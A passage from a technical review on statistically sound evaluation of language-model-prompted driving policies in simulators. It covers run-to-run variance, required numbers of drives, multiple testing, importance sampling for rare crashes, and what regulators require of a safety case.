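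Training adds variation too. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) ran an identical set-up twice in MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator. The share of drives ending in a catastrophe differed between the two by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels, so a method with no effect could appear to prevent seven catastrophes per hundred drives. On the easiest level, the share ranged from 8% to 50% across runs with different seeds.

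A prompt-adapted policy has no new training run, but one lucky set of drives in its buffer can make the method look good, just as one lucky training run can. The language model may also give different answers to the same prompt. The experimenter should therefore test many independently filled buffers, repeat some drives with the same buffer, and alternate between the arms of the experiment on the same computer so that its load affects them equally.

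*MOVER*, a driving model tested on Bench2Drive, is a useful example of careful reporting. *MOVER* (2026) compares three training runs with three matched runs of a control. The new version completed between one and five more of the 220 routes each time. But with three pairs, even a perfect record has a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

if the methods are equally good, counting a perfect record in either direction. The paper accordingly calls the gain consistent in direction but statistically unresolved.

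### How many drives?

If a policy has a crash probability $p$ on each drive, it completes $n$ independent drives without a crash with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy drives 220 routes without a crash, the upper 95% bound on its crash rate is about 1.4%, or one crash in every 73 drives. The bound applies only to drives like those in the test. Each Bench2Drive route contains a staged danger, so 1.4% isn't a bound for ordinary roads. Driving the same 220 routes three times also doesn't give 660 independent drives.

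Showing an improvement usually takes more drives. Statisticians often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the crash rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of independent drives needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Crash rate without and with adaptation | Drives per arm |
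|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

With 220 drives per arm, there is only about an even chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 10% to 5%. With good matching, about 210 matched pairs would be enough if the two arms shared crashes as in the first McNemar example. Showing that the gain is specific to fog is harder because all four crash rates are uncertain. For the first row of the four-arm table, it would take about 730 unmatched drives per arm.

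Drives that share an experience buffer aren't independent. If each buffer covers $m$ drives and outcomes within a buffer have correlation $\rho$, the experimenter needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many drives as if they were independent. With 20 drives per buffer and a correlation of only 0.05, the number needed rises from 430 to about 840, spread over 42 separately filled buffers.

Running this many drives is slow with a language model. At GPT-4's 16 seconds per decision in LimSim++, a one-minute drive with one decision per second takes 16 minutes of computing, and four arms of 430 drives each would take one simulator 19 days. Newer models may be much quicker, and several simulators can run at once, so the computing time hardly justifies testing a safety claim on a handful of drives.

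### Seventy-two chances to find something

Khurram and colleagues report three scores in each of 24 combinations of town, weather and traffic, or 72 results per method. Suppose an experimenter tested each one for a difference and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. A useless method would then produce 3.6 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

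$$1 - 0.95^{72} \approx 97.5\%$$

This figure isn't exact because the real tests would be related, but picking the best results afterwards would still be misleading. Comparing ICRL with four alternatives raises the number of tests to 288.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. With 72 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.07% instead of 5%, and detecting a fall in the crash rate from 10% to 5% would take almost 1,000 drives per arm in every condition. An experiment needs far fewer drives if it has one main comparison, chosen in advance, such as the crash rate in dense fog and dense traffic. The other results can then be treated as suggestions for later tests.

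### What averages hide

An adapted policy can crash less often but more severely. If adaptation replaces ten collisions at 10 km/h with five at 50 km/h, the number of crashes halves, but their total kinetic energy rises by a factor of 12.5 because energy grows with the square of speed. A report should therefore list the impact speed of each crash and what the car hit.

A combined score can also improve when the crash rate barely changes. Koran and colleagues compared driving scores on 20 paired routes, each driven three times, and found a statistically significant gain. But collisions per kilometre fell from 1.647 to 1.609, or 2%. The distances and rates imply roughly 500 collisions for each version over the three runs, so chance alone could easily change the rate by 6%, and these figures don't show that the car crashed less per kilometre.

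The driving score can also penalize a car for stopping when it should. This is true even of the revised version that Koran and colleagues used, which no longer rewards a car for giving up early on a long route. Bulat and colleagues used two parked cars to close off a road in steps. At the widths that were too narrow to pass, SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2 points, while three drivers that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

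They propose scoring the decision instead. Their measure, decision accuracy, averages how often the car passes without contact when there is room and how often it stops when there isn't. A car that always stops gets 0.5, and one that always goes gets at most 0.5. They also tested left turns across oncoming traffic, which resemble the foggy lane change because the car has to wait for a gap. TFv6, the best learned policy by decision accuracy, waited in six of the 29 runs where the gaps were too short, and most of the other learned policies never waited.

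None of these tests involved fog, but the method would work well for it. An experimenter could vary the distance to a vehicle in the left lane and record the shortest gap at which the policy moves over, first in clear weather and then in fog. A policy that misjudges distances would accept gaps that are too short, and an overcautious one would refuse gaps that are long enough. Averaging the policy's results over a few random encounters could miss both errors.

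When crashes happen also matters. Suppose a policy crashes on 10% of foggy drives without adaptation. With adaptation, it crashes on 20% of the first five drives, while it is still exploring, and on 5% of the next 15. Its average over the 20 drives is 8.75%, which is lower than without adaptation, but if the fog usually lifts after five drives, adaptation has doubled the risk. The results should therefore show the crash rate for each drive, counting from when the buffer was empty.

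After driving in fog, the policy has a buffer full of high rewards for driving at 30 km/h. When the weather clears, it may keep driving at that speed on a road where everyone else drives at 50, or it may overcorrect and drive too fast in the next fog bank. Testing for both failures requires a sequence such as clear, fog, clear and fog again, without emptying the buffer in between. The unadapted policy should drive the same sequence for comparison.

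### Looking for rare crashes

Ordinary random driving wastes most of a simulator's time on uneventful roads. An experimenter can choose dangerous situations more often and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If situation $x_i$ occurs with probability $p(x_i)$ on the road and $q(x_i)$ in the test, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{crash}_i \,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

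where $\text{crash}_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if not.

Suppose one foggy drive in 1,000 includes a stopped car just beyond the visible distance, and the policy hits it 20% of the time. The overall crash rate is then one in 5,000, or 0.02%. If the experimenter puts such a car into 500 of 1,000 test drives, the policy will crash about 100 times. Counting each crash as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash gives 0.2 crashes per 1,000 drives, which is the correct rate. The typical error would be about 9% of that rate. Randomly sampled foggy drives would give the same precision only after more than 600,000 drives.

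In 2016, Ding Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to unsafe cut-ins, using recorded lane changes by human drivers to estimate how often each kind occurs. They reported that their method made the evaluation about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster.

The calculation in the example assumes we know how often stopped cars appear. If they appear on one foggy drive in 500, twice as often as assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. The example also assumes that the policy crashes only in this situation. The other 500 test drives had no crashes, but by the 3/n rule the crash rate in all other situations could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimated rate. An adapted policy may well fail in a new situation, for instance by driving so slowly that a truck hits it from behind.

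*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) searches for danger more aggressively. Its program first saves the path that the tested policy drives through recorded traffic. It then picks a new path for another vehicle from 32 candidates, favouring plausible, smooth paths that would collide early with the saved one. The policy drives the scene again with this vehicle in its way. UniAD and VAD both scored lower in this traffic.

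Such a search is good at finding weaknesses, but its crash rate doesn't estimate the crash rate on the road, because the program picks the worst candidate and doesn't weight the result afterwards to correct for this. It also tailors the traffic to each policy, so an adapted and an unadapted policy would face different dangers. For a fair comparison, the experimenter could pool the scenes found for each policy and run both policies through all of them.

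### From a simulator to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case but doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Showing that a prompted policy is safer than the same policy without a prompt would therefore not be enough, since both could drive less safely than a careful human in fog.

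The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to support this figure from road experience alone. Simulation is therefore hard to avoid, and the regulation accepts it as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible. This includes showing how accurately the tools reproduce real data and whether they suit the vehicle's intended operating conditions.

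To support a claim about fog, the simulator should be checked against real measurements of the quantities that determine whether a car crashes. A developer could measure the visibility in a fog chamber, record the distance at which the policy detects a dark car, and repeat the test in the simulator. On a wetted track, the developer could compare real and simulated stopping distances from several speeds. If the real car needs clearly more distance than the simulated car, any simulated near miss on that surface could be a crash in reality. The adapted and unadapted policies should also drive some of the same scenarios on the track, with soft dummy vehicles, to check that the simulator at least ranks the policies correctly. The developer also needs road data, which supplies the probabilities $p(x)$ for rare situations.

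Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. It clearly isn't sufficient, but it may not be necessary either, because a policy trained on real images might fail in CARLA only because the streets look artificial.

The safety case should cover only the weather in which the policy was tested. If the track tests went down to a visibility of 100 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.4, they are not evidence that the car is safe in thicker fog or on ice. The car also has to detect when conditions are outside those limits, which is the issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

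A policy that learns from its prompt is also hard to test because its behaviour keeps changing after approval. The developer tests it with certain buffers, but each car on the road fills its own. A safety case could require the buffer to be fixed before release, but the policy then couldn't learn on the road. Or it could let the buffer change and rely mainly on a separate controller like the one in *VLM-CASE*. The developer would then have to show that this controller enforces its limits even when the language model has learned the wrong lesson.
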